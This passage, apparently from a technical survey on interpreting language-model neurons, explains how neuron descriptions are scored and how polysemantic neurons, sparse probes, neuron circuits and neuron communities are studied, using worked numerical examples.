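For example, if the actual activations at four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 1, 9 and 0, the score is 0.95. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

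Most neurons scored badly. The descriptions explained more than half the variance (a correlation above 0.71) for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8 but that most of these were "not very interesting". Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions, though people still wrote better ones. The neurons came from a 2019 model, and GPT-4, which described them, dates from 2023. Some of the low scores were probably due to GPT-4's limitations, but others may come from neurons that no short description fits.

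### Top-and-random scoring

Even the high scores were less impressive than they looked, because half of the excerpts used for scoring were top examples. This top-and-random scoring can reverse the ranking of two descriptions. Suppose we score the example neuron on ten excerpts, five with one type A token each and five random. Of the 640 tokens, 5 are type A and about 32 are type B. The description "A" then scores 0.92 and "B" scores 0.37, whereas over the whole corpus "A" scores 0.65 and "B" scores 0.75.

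Top examples were included because a small random sample will usually contain no activations for a neuron that is active on one token in 100,000, which leaves the correlation undefined. A large random sample solves this but takes a lot of compute when a language model has to predict the neuron's activation on every token.

Sampling from bins requires fewer tokens, but the score then needs a correction. Suppose we draw 100 tokens each of type A, type B and everything else. Without a correction, "A" scores 0.99 and "B" scores −0.36, which is even more misleading than top-and-random scoring. Weighting each token by the number of corpus tokens it represents (10 for each A, 500 for each B and 9,490 for each of the others) restores the correlations of 0.65 and 0.75. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) uses a related method, importance sampling, to estimate correlation scores for a vision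 model's neurons from about 200 inputs.

### Detection tests, precision and recall

A simpler test checks only whether the neuron is active. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a language model reads a description and a shuffled list of texts and picks the ones that should activate the unit. *Recall*, the share of activating texts that fit the description, is low when the description is too narrow. *Precision*, the share of texts fitting the description that activate the neuron, is low when the description is too broad.

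A description's precision depends heavily on the mix of texts used to score it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) typically scores a description on 50 activating and 50 random passages. Suppose a neuron is active in one text in 1,000, and its description fits all of those texts and 1% of the others. On 50 active and 50 inactive texts, the expected precision is about 99%. In a corpus of 100,000 texts, the description fits 100 active texts and 999 inactive ones, so its precision is about 9%. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for this work, therefore calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision and suggests using closely related ones.

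In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each description and checked whether the neuron activated. To measure recall, they searched a corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. For instance, a neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these neurons, descriptions with higher simulation scores did not tend to have better precision and recall.

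They show why the simulation score missed these errors. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the score will reflect this only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts contain it, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. This is a strict test of descriptions based on top examples, because a barely positive activation counts as much as the neuron's maximum. The low recall may therefore partly reflect weak activations that have little effect on the model.

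### Checking the scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 scoring measures using neurons whose correct concept was known or that had a good match among labelled concepts. One test removes half of the concept's labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. Another doubles the number of labelled inputs by adding the label to random inputs that lacked it, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. A third test checks how consistently each measure ranks correct descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.

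| Measure | Neurons whose score fell with missing labels | Neurons whose score fell with extra labels | Ranking of correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision alone | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
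| Recall alone | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation, uniform sampling | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

Only five measures passed both checks: the first three in the table, cosine similarity, and intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and have the concept's label by the number that do either. Most of the others failed because neurons rarely activate and concepts rarely occur. When a concept occurs in one input in 1,000, doubling its positive labels affects only 0.1% of inputs, so a measure dominated by inactive inputs barely changes.

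Top-and-random correlation may have done poorly partly because it used a sample of only 50 inputs. But its main weakness is that it fails to penalise broad descriptions, as expected from Huang and colleagues' example. The extra labels in these checks were random, whereas a real description that is too broad covers related things, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds to pets. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the check with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They consider passing the checks necessary for a reliable measure, but not sufficient.

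For now, correlation over a uniform or correctly weighted sample is the best-supported single score. *NeuronScope* (2026), a recent method for polysemantic neurons, also uses correlation on held-out text. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) instead has a language model choose the better of two descriptions for a strongly activating text. The prompt tells the model not to penalise a description for covering extra themes, so this comparison mostly measures recall and cannot detect descriptions that are too broad.

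Scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that most of the variation in scores comes from choices in the scoring pipeline. The choice of corpus also determines which SAE latents can be scored, since some may not activate on it often enough. A new method is therefore best compared with an older one on the same neurons, texts and simulator.

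### A neuron's effect on the output

A description can predict all of a neuron's activations without explaining what the neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences.

Ablation scoring tests whether a description captures the activations that matter to the output. It replaces the neuron's real activations with simulated ones and measures how far the model's behaviour changes. In Oikarinen and Weng's version,

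score = 1 − (total |L_sim − L|) / (total |L_mean − L|),

where L is the model's normal loss on an input, L_sim is its loss with the simulated activation, and L_mean is its loss with the neuron fixed at its mean. If fixing the neuron at its mean changes the loss by 0.010 on average and the simulated activations change it by 0.004, the score is 0.6. Mistakes on inputs where the neuron hardly affects the output cost little. But a good score still doesn't say what the effect is.

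Huang and colleagues tested that more directly. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. They report that such changes had little to no effect, even for the neurons with the most confident descriptions. The descriptions could still be right about what activates the neurons. GPT-2 XL has many neurons with similar descriptions, and changing one may do little while the others still carry the original year.

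### NeuronLens

If a neuron responds to different things at different strengths, it may be possible to remove one of them and leave the rest alone. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose a method for this called NeuronLens. For each neuron and each concept, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations on texts with that concept, and assign the concept the range

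μ − τσ to μ + τσ.

They set τ to 2.5, which covers about 98.8% of a normal distribution. To erase a concept, they set a neuron to zero only when its activation falls in the concept's range. For example, if a neuron's activations on sports articles have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the range is 1 to 3. An activation of 2.3 becomes 0, while one of 4.1 stays the same.

The erasure tests used datasets that sort texts into classes, such as the four news topics of AG-News and the 14 article categories of DBPedia-14. Haider and colleagues masked the 30% or 50% of neurons with the highest activations for one class, in the second-to-last layer. They then measured accuracy on that class and on the others. The table gives some of the changes, in percentage points:

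| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neurons | Target class, ranges | Other classes, whole neurons | Other classes, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

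Range masking erased the target class about as well as masking whole neurons and did up to 25 points less harm to the other classes. The 25-point difference was in Llama on DBPedia-14, where the other classes still lost 66 points under range masking, so the erasure was far from selective. It was much more selective in GPT-2 on the same dataset. Range masking also did less damage to Llama's general language modelling. With the AG-News masks, Llama's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 8.0 under range masking and to 12.8 when whole neurons were masked.

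Overlapping ranges would explain the remaining damage. Two classes with the same standard deviation have separate ranges only if their means are at least 5σ apart. If the means differ by 1σ, erasing one class's range also sets about 93% of the other class's activations to zero.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to MLP neurons. NeuronLens works on coordinates of the hidden state between layers, where activations within a class are close to normally distributed. Many MLP neurons are near zero on most text, so the formula can pick out the wrong values for them. Suppose a neuron is at 0 on 90% of a concept's texts and at 5 on the other 10%. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1.5, so the range is −3.25 to 4.25, which includes all the zeros but excludes every activation of 5.

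The concepts are also dataset classes, which someone has to label in advance and are much broader than most of the properties in this section. Haider and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it is among the most active for more than one class. One of their pairs is positive and negative film reviews, and a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be highly active for both, so it could count as polysemantic. BERT and GPT-2 were fine-tuned to separate the classes, which may itself have pushed the classes' activations into separate ranges. The less selective results for Llama, which had no such training, fit that explanation, though the models differ in other ways too.

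## Explaining one neuron with several features

A single description of a polysemantic neuron is usually incomplete or vague, so researchers also explain such neurons with several features. One way is to sort the texts that activate the neuron into groups and describe each group. Another is to take directions from a dictionary for the residual stream and calculate how much each one adds to the neuron's input. Sorting texts is easier, but the calculation can show what made the neuron activate on a particular text.

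### Sorting texts with PRISM

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that gives each neuron five descriptions:

1. **Sample.** Run the model on 512-token excerpts of web text and average the neuron's activation over each excerpt. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1%, not just the very highest.
2. **Cluster.** Turn each excerpt into a vector with a separate text-embedding model, and sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means.
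3. **Label.** Show Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster, with the strongest tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what they share.

The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the five descriptions, so a *low* score suggests a polysemantic neuron. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but its PRISM descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. For another neuron, nearly all the descriptions mentioned units of time. A low score can also come from bad descriptions. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B often scored about as low as sets of randomly chosen descriptions, so either these neurons are very polysemantic or Gemini labelled them poorly.

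To test a description, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The description score is the AUROC for separating these texts from random ones by the neuron's average activation. The table compares PRISM with earlier methods that give one description, averaged over about 60 neurons or latents per model:

| Model and unit | Best of PRISM's five | Mean of the five | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
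| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small, SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five descriptions has an advantage over a single one. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL's neurons descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single descriptions. With each neuron's own descriptions, PRISM's best of five averaged 0.85, which is good evidence that it usually finds at least one accurate description. But the other four averaged only 0.60, not far above the 0.52 average for descriptions taken from other neurons.

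The low scores for SAE latents may be partly due to the formula, which gives no credit for ties. A latent that is inactive on both kinds of text scores 0 instead of 0.5, and sparse latents are much more likely than neurons to be inactive on both. The table is therefore weak evidence that neurons are easier to describe than latents.

PRISM also explains weak activations poorly. For GPT-2 XL, the best-of-five score was 0.85 whether PRISM sampled from the top 1% of excerpts or the top quarter. It fell to 0.69 with the bottom quarter, about the same as when Gemini labelled random groups of sentences (0.68).

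A more basic problem is that the clusters don't depend on what the neuron responds to in each text. If a neuron responds to the word "however", the embedding model may still sort the texts that activate it into sport, law and cooking, because topic is the most obvious difference between them.

### Revising descriptions with NeuronScope

PRISM doesn't use a description's score to improve the description. *NeuronScope* adds this feedback:

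1. GPT-4o reads strongly activating excerpts from chat logs and web pages and writes several rough descriptions.
2. It splits these into single conditions, each beginning "This neuron activates when".
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions. It chooses the number of groups itself, and the condition nearest a group's centre represents the group.
4. A smaller model uses each representative to predict activations on held-out text. The score is the correlation with the real activations.
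5. GPT-4o sees the earlier versions with their scores and proposes eight revisions. The best one goes into the next round, for up to five rounds.

The tests covered the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models:

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
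| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Revision raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, though some of this gain may come from choosing the highest-scoring of up to 40 revisions. The main comparison is between NeuronScope with and without revision, so it shows that feedback helps, but not that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one.

Clustering a neuron's descriptions can keep near-duplicates and lose a distinct meaning, as happened in one published example from layer 5 of Llama. GPT-4o's first rough description of the neuron was about calculation, and the others were about comments and faulty code. Of the six final descriptions, three involve the "#" symbol or the start of a comment, and none mentions calculation. A better score for each final description would not reveal that calculation is missing.

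### Giving each concept a weight

A list of meanings doesn't show how strongly the neuron responds to each one. The linear explanations of Oikarinen and Weng do, by predicting the activation as a weighted sum, such as

w₁ · P(dog) + w₂ · P(pet),

where P is the probability that an image contains the concept. Either human labels or a model that matches images with text can supply the probabilities. A sparse regression narrows a long list of concepts to the most promising ones, and a search then adds them one at a time, up to a maximum of ten.

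The weights are fitted to the whole activation range. For the earlier neuron, which has an activation of 6 on type A tokens and 1 on type B, the explanation "6A + 1B" is exactly right. Compositional explanations, which Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020, join concepts with "and", "or" and "not" and treat each activation as either on or off. The best such explanation here is "A or B". It identifies every active token, but its correlation with the actual activations is only 0.84 because it predicts the same value for both types.

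Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron in ResNet-50 that they call mostly monosemantic. It responds more strongly to some kinds of bird than to others, which the label "birds" would hide. They report that linear explanations scored more than three times as high as earlier methods on ablation scoring. These results come from vision models. Applying the method to a language model requires a list of candidate concepts and a judgement of whether each one is present at each token, both of which dictionary latents could supply.

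### Neuron embeddings

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, also sorts texts, but uses the neuron's weights to do it. He takes the vector h that the MLP receives at the activating token and multiplies each coordinate by the neuron's input weight for that coordinate:

e = (h₁w₁, h₂w₂, h₃w₃, …).

The coordinates of e add up to w·h, the neuron's input before the bias. Foote compares the e vectors by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) and merges clusters until the remaining clusters are more than 0.5 apart.

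Suppose w = (1, 1, 0) and two texts give h = (3, 0, 5) and h = (0, 3, 5). The third weight is 0, so the neuron gets an input of 3 from each text. The cosine distance between the two h vectors is only 0.26, because both contain the irrelevant 5. The neuron embeddings are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), which are a distance of 1 apart, so the texts stay in separate clusters.

Foote applied this to every neuron in GPT-2 small, using up to 100 examples per neuron, each with an activation of at least 75% of the neuron's maximum. The median distance within clusters was 0.21, compared with 0.31 when he clustered the h vectors themselves, and the distance between clusters was 0.73, compared with 0.63. For one neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered those of a second behaviour by almost 50 to 1, so a person reading the top 20 examples would probably have missed the second one.

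This method has a weakness because it treats the coordinates of the residual stream as meaningful. If we rotate the first two axes in the example by 45 degrees, the weights become (1.41, 0, 0) and the texts become (2.12, −2.12, 5) and (2.12, 2.12, 5). The neuron still computes the same result, but both embeddings are now (3, 0, 0), so the two texts would fall into one cluster. Tighter clusters therefore do not prove that the grouping is right. A better method would divide w·h among meaningful directions instead of arbitrary axes.

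### A neuron's input as a sum over latents

The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) provide candidates for such directions. If we write the reconstruction as a sum over latents, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does, and add the reconstruction error ε, we get the activation exactly:

h = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + ε.

If s is the normalisation's scaling factor at that position, and w and b include its fixed parts, the neuron's input before its nonlinearity is

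p = (w·h)/s + b.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

p = [z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·b_dec + w·ε]/s + b.

Each latent therefore contributes its activation zᵢ times a fixed coefficient w·dᵢ, divided by s, to the neuron's input. Because dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, we can calculate this coefficient once from the weights. The latent raises the neuron's input if the coefficient is positive and lowers it if the coefficient is negative.

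The SAE has to be trained on the residual stream at the point where the neuron reads it. An SAE trained on the previous layer's output leaves out whatever the attention block in the neuron's layer adds before the MLP.

The SAE's error ε can also contribute to a neuron's input. If an SAE explains 91% of the variance, an activation 10 units from the mean might have an error of length 3. A neuron whose weights w point along that error could get much of its input from it, so w·ε needs checking for each neuron.

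An exact sum isn't evidence that the latents match the model's features, even if the error is small. The equation holds for any dictionary, including one with random directions, because ε makes up the difference. *Gemma Scope* (2024) calls learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features the model is thought to represent. A latent is useful for explaining a neuron only if it has passed its own tests.

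To rank the latents, we need their typical contributions as well as their coefficients. A latent with a coefficient of 0.1 and a usual activation of 20 contributes 2, while one with a coefficient of 0.6 and a usual activation of 1 contributes 0.6. Subtracting each latent's average contribution also helps, because a latent that is nearly always active can contribute a lot without explaining why the neuron responds to one text and not another.

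A gated neuron needs two of these sums, one for the gate value g and one for the value u that it multiplies. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, offer a simplification for strong activations. When g is large, the neuron's activation is close to

g·u = [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]/4.

A strong positive activation therefore needs a large g + u, and a strong negative one needs a large g − u. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign, with its own input direction. This gives each latent a single coefficient again, but the approximation is poor for weak activations.

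### Equal activations with different causes

Suppose a ReLU neuron has coefficients of 0.6 for feature A, 0.3 for feature B and −0.4 for feature C. For simplicity, let s be 1 and the error and constants be 0.

| A | B | C | Neuron's input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | −1.0 | 0 |

The first two rows both have an activation of 3, so we cannot tell from the activation alone whether A or B caused it. This limits explanations based on activation ranges, such as NeuronLens. If texts with A and texts with B both produce values around 3, setting activations in that range to zero removes the response to both. With the sum, we can subtract only A's contribution, which lowers the input from 3 to 0 in the first row and leaves it at 3 in the second.

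A weak activation doesn't have to come from a weak feature. In the third row, A is as strong as in the first, but C cancels two-thirds of its effect. In the fourth row, C makes the neuron inactive. Methods that sort only strongly activating texts are unlikely to find C, because C keeps texts out of the sample. Researchers would notice only that some texts that fit the description of A don't activate the neuron, without knowing why.

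Normalisation adds another ambiguity. If s were 2, the first row would give an input of 1.5 although A is still at 5.

Researchers can test a latent's calculated contribution by removing the latent from the residual stream and recomputing the neuron's output. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) removes latents by subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the original activation, which leaves the SAE's reconstruction error ε in place. Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction would also remove ε, which could itself change the neuron's output. The subtraction also slightly changes s, so the measured effect can differ from the calculated one.

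Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B activates strongly on "red", but also on words such as "transparent", "visible" and "appearing". They coloured each strong activation by the most active latent of a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the MLP layer. One latent picked out only "red", another mostly fairness and openness in communication, and a third appearance and visibility.

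To test whether this works more generally, they looked at 50 neurons in the same layer. For each neuron, they showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the top ten texts from each of two groups and asked which group a new text belonged to. It was right 93.7% of the time for groups based on transcoder latents, and 93.3% for groups that k-means made from the activity of the layer's other neurons. So the transcoder was no better than k-means at forming distinct groups. This test shows that a judge can tell the groups apart, but not that the neuron treats them differently.

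Latents also match neurons only loosely. In another transcoder for that layer, the neuron with weights closest to an active latent's was among the layer's 128 most active neurons only 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski add that a neuron's latents seldom cover all its activations, partly because some activations don't belong to any clear theme.

### How many features one neuron has

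Almost every latent has some effect on almost every neuron, because a latent's direction is hardly ever exactly orthogonal to a neuron's input weights. Most of the coefficients are small, but they still change the neuron's input, even if they are only interference. A count of features per neuron therefore depends on the cut-off and on what counts as a connection:

| Study | What it counts | Result |
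|---|---|---|
| Anders | Latents whose direction lies closer to this neuron's axis than to any other neuron's | A handful for many neurons, 475 for one |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Transcoder latents whose input and output directions both closely match the neuron's | Median of 2 for neurons with any match |
| NeuronScope | Groups of descriptions of strongly activating texts | 2.2 to 5.5 on average |

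*How polysemantic can one neuron be?* (Anders, 2024) reports the highest count, 475 latents with the same closest neuron, in a two-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Anders used an SAE with 32,768 latents on the activations of the MLP's neurons, not on the residual stream they read. A latent can be only weakly aligned with its closest neuron, because most of the latents Anders examined were spread over more than ten neurons. The latents that were easiest to interpret were only weakly aligned with this neuron. The count is therefore the number of directions closer to this neuron than to any other, not the number of different things that activate it.

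Shabalin and Piotrowski's count is low because their test is strict. Most matched neurons had one latent for positive activations and one for negative, and occasionally a duplicate of one of them. In the Gemma layer they studied, these latents were active only about a third as often as the neurons they matched, so they left most of the neurons' activity unexplained.

Dictionary size affects the count too. If a larger SAE splits one latent into ten narrower ones, all ten will have similar coefficients for the neuron, although the neuron hasn't changed. It makes sense to group such latents before counting them.

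A latent can also stand for more than one thing. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) listed the 80 most active units for each of several concepts and measured how much the lists overlapped. The lists overlapped less for SAE latents than for neurons, and less for a dictionary of about 65,000 latents than for one of about 16,000. But some latents still appeared on more than one list.

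### How many features to keep

Since no count is correct for every purpose, a practical rule is to add a feature only if it improves prediction on texts that played no part in fitting the explanation. Oikarinen and Weng's search for linear explanations works roughly like this, with 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test. For a language model's neuron, the steps would be:

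1. Choose the feature that best predicts the activation by itself.
2. Try each remaining candidate together with the features already chosen, and keep the best one. For latents, predict the neuron's input and then apply its nonlinearity, so that features like C can count.
3. Measure the prediction on the validation texts. Stop when a new feature adds less than a fixed amount, such as 0.01 of correlation.
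4. Use the test texts once, for the score to report.

If the correlations with one to five features are 0.62, 0.78, 0.84, 0.845 and 0.843, the search should stop at three features. The same rule works for groups of texts, where a group should be split only if two descriptions predict the neuron better than one.

Other signs can show that the number is wrong:

| What to check | Too many groups | Too few groups |
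|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Two have nearly the same meaning | One is very vague, or needs "or" to join unrelated things |
| Held-out texts | Merging two groups doesn't make predictions worse | Many of the errors share a property |
| New texts that fit a description | Texts for two descriptions are hard to tell apart and activate the neuron equally | Some kinds of matching text reliably activate the neuron and others don't |
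| A new sample or random seed | The boundaries between groups move | The same texts fit badly every time |

PRISM's neuron for units of time has too many groups, because k-means had to make five. The Gemma neuron would have too few if "red" and "transparent" shared a group. The label for that group might be something like "visual properties", which would also cover "round" and "striped" whether or not they activate the neuron.

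The prediction rule can still leave out a feature that matters to someone studying rare but strong activations. Suppose the neuron with an activation of 6 on type A and 1 on type B is run on a million tokens, of which only 20 are type A and 50,000 are type B. Its 20 strongest activations would all be on type A. But B alone would have a correlation of 0.99 with the neuron's activation, and adding A would improve this by less than 0.01, so the search would drop A. Running the search again on only the strongest activations would find A.

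## Finding groups of neurons that work together

A feature or calculation can depend on several neurons, in which case descriptions of the individual neurons miss what the group does. To find a group, researchers can fit a classifier that detects a property using only a few neurons, or measure which neurons most affect the model's output on a task. A method from November 2026 instead searches millions of prompts for neurons that repeatedly matter at the same time, so researchers don't have to choose a property or task in advance.

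### Sparse probing

A sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use at most k neurons. It takes the MLP activations at a token and predicts whether a labelled property, such as French text, is present. Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 3,072 neurons has about 4.8 billion possible groups of three. A fast approach is to fit a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, fit a new probe on them alone, and repeat, lowering k from 256 to 1. Slower algorithms can guarantee finding the best group when k is small.

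Researchers then plot the F1 score on held-out text against k. If the score is high at k = 1, one neuron is enough to detect the property. A score that is low at k = 1 and high at k = 3 is harder to interpret. The property may be in superposition, with three polysemantic neurons that each respond to it and to other things, so that only their sum identifies it. It could also be a union, such as "athlete" if the model has separate neurons for footballers, swimmers and runners, or a combination, such as "living female footballer" if it has neurons for living people, women and football. Researchers can recognise a union because usually only one of its neurons is active on each example. To distinguish superposition from a combination, they have to check what else activates each neuron.

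In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes to look for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included two-word phrases such as "social security". In early layers, single neurons separated such phrases almost perfectly from phrases that shared only one of the words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also activated on many unrelated phrases.

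Summing the activations of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from other phrases. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 4 on "social security" and 6 on some other phrase that leaves the other two neurons inactive. Each neuron then activates most strongly on a phrase other than "social security", but the sum is 12 for "social security" and 6 for each of the other phrases. This arrangement suits two-word phrases because only one can end at a given token, so the model never has to recover two at once.

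Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that each seemed to represent one property, such as French text. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, and hardly affected other languages. The largest model has over 40 times as many neurons as the smallest, so other neurons may carry the same information.

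A neuron can also score well as a detector of one thing while responding to others. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score.

Sparse probes can also miss members of a group. If two neurons detect French equally well, a probe with k = 1 uses only one of them, and the curve is flat from there because adding the other doesn't improve the score. Researchers can find the other neuron by excluding the chosen one and fitting the probe again. Like any probe, a sparse probe doesn't show that the model uses the neurons.

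### Circuits built from neurons

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that accounts for its behaviour on a task. Researchers usually built fine-grained circuits from SAE or transcoder latents because they expected neurons to be too polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) tested that expectation on subject–verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a singular and a plural verb after openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", and each opening was paired with one that needed the other verb form.

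They scored each neuron by

(activation on the original − activation on its partner) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how fast the gap between the two verbs' logits changes with the neuron's activation. If a neuron goes from 1 to 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to the gap, its score is 1.

The gradient can change between the two activations. The usual fix is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between them, ten in this case. RelP needs only one backward pass because it treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor the step applied to that input. For example, if an activation function turns 2 into 1.76, RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.88.

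After choosing the neurons with the highest scores, Arora and colleagues fixed all the others at their means and measured

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none).

Here m is the average logit gap. It is m_full in the normal model, m_circuit when only the circuit keeps its real activations, and m_none when nothing does. Completeness uses the same formula but fixes the circuit's activations at their means and keeps the real activations everywhere else. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0. For example, if m_full is 4 and m_none is 0, a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 if the gap is 3.6 when only the circuit keeps its real activations, and a completeness of 0.1 if the gap is 0.4 when only the circuit is fixed at its means.

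In a model with about 459,000 neurons, about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. These two counts treat a neuron at two token positions as two neurons. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents, but RelP removed this difference. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output. These are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, and circuits built from them needed about 100 times as many units. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, which an SAE circuit may have to include as an extra part.

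These results come from short template sentences with one grammatical choice. They show that neurons can form small circuits, but not that the circuits are easy to read. A circuit restricted to selected connections as well as selected neurons needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

Arora and colleagues also looked at questions that need an intermediate step, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution on that question picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model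 name the capitals of other states.

Changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. The experiment is good evidence that the model finds the state before the capital. But the 23 neurons are a hand-picked part of the circuit, so the other 234 may do things that the six labels don't cover.

### Neuron communities

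Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, look for groups without choosing a task. They applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B:

1. **Attribution.** Run the model on 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. At the last token of each, score every neuron by |h × gradient|, where h is its activation and the gradient is that of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
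2. **Graph.** Count how often each pair of neurons makes these lists together, and connect pairs that do so much more often than chance would predict. If two neurons each appear on 1% of prompts, chance predicts 1,000 joint appearances, give or take about 32. A count of 1,300 would be more than nine standard deviations above that, which passes the cut-off of eight.
3. **Communities.** Use the Leiden algorithm, which divides a graph into densely connected groups, at six resolutions. Higher resolutions give smaller groups. Keep groups of up to 128 neurons, and set aside 17 "always-on" neurons that appear on more than 20% of prompts.
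4. **Tests.** On another 10 million prompts, set MLP neurons to zero at the last token in some or all of the layers that the community spans. Measure the KL divergence between the original and the new predictions.

If the model was certain of its prediction, a KL of 0.7 means that the token's probability fell to about 50%, and a KL of 0.2 means that it fell to about 82%. A community has to pass three tests on the same prompt and the same layers. The last column gives the results for one community, which handles the word "an":

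| Test | Neurons left on in those layers | Required KL | Median KL for "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | All except the community | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Layer necessity | Only the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |
| Sufficiency | The community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |

Without the layer-necessity test, any community would look sufficient in layers that hardly affect the prediction.

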